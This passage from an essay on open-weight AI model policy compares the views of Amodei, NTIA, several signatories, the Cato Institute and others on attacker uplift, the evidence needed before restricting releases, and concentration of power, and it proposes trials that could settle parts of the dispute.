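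The signatories and Amodei disagree partly about uplift. Researchers could test that part by giving the same open model to people defending a network and people attacking it, then measuring how much each side improved. Researchers could also test Concordia AI and Z.AI's claim about resources by asking groups with different budgets to get a large model working. Alexander's assumption of gradual growth is harder to check in advance, though repeating trials on successive models would show whether uplift was rising smoothly or in jumps.

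NTIA and Amodei differ more over what to do while the evidence is missing. NTIA wanted strong evidence of harm before restricting a release, while Amodei wants developers to test before they release. Better data would narrow that difference but not remove it, because someone has to bear the risk of being wrong in the meantime. Greenblatt's judgement also depends on values, because it involves deciding whether to accept likely deaths in the next few years for a chance of preventing many more later.

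The disagreements about power are deeper. The signatories fear dependence on a few companies, and Alexander shares some of that fear, writing that open weights could decide whether people become "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". The Cato Institute is more concerned about the government's power over the industry. Amodei most fears that authoritarian governments will build stronger models than the US has, and he says that whether they publish the weights makes no difference to that threat. He would limit China's access to advanced chips even if a trial found that open models gave attackers no uplift.

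The signatories ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", so by their own standard, a trial that found a large uplift for attackers should move them towards restrictions. They would still have reason to worry about concentration, since restricting open models would leave the strongest AI with the few companies they already think have too much control.
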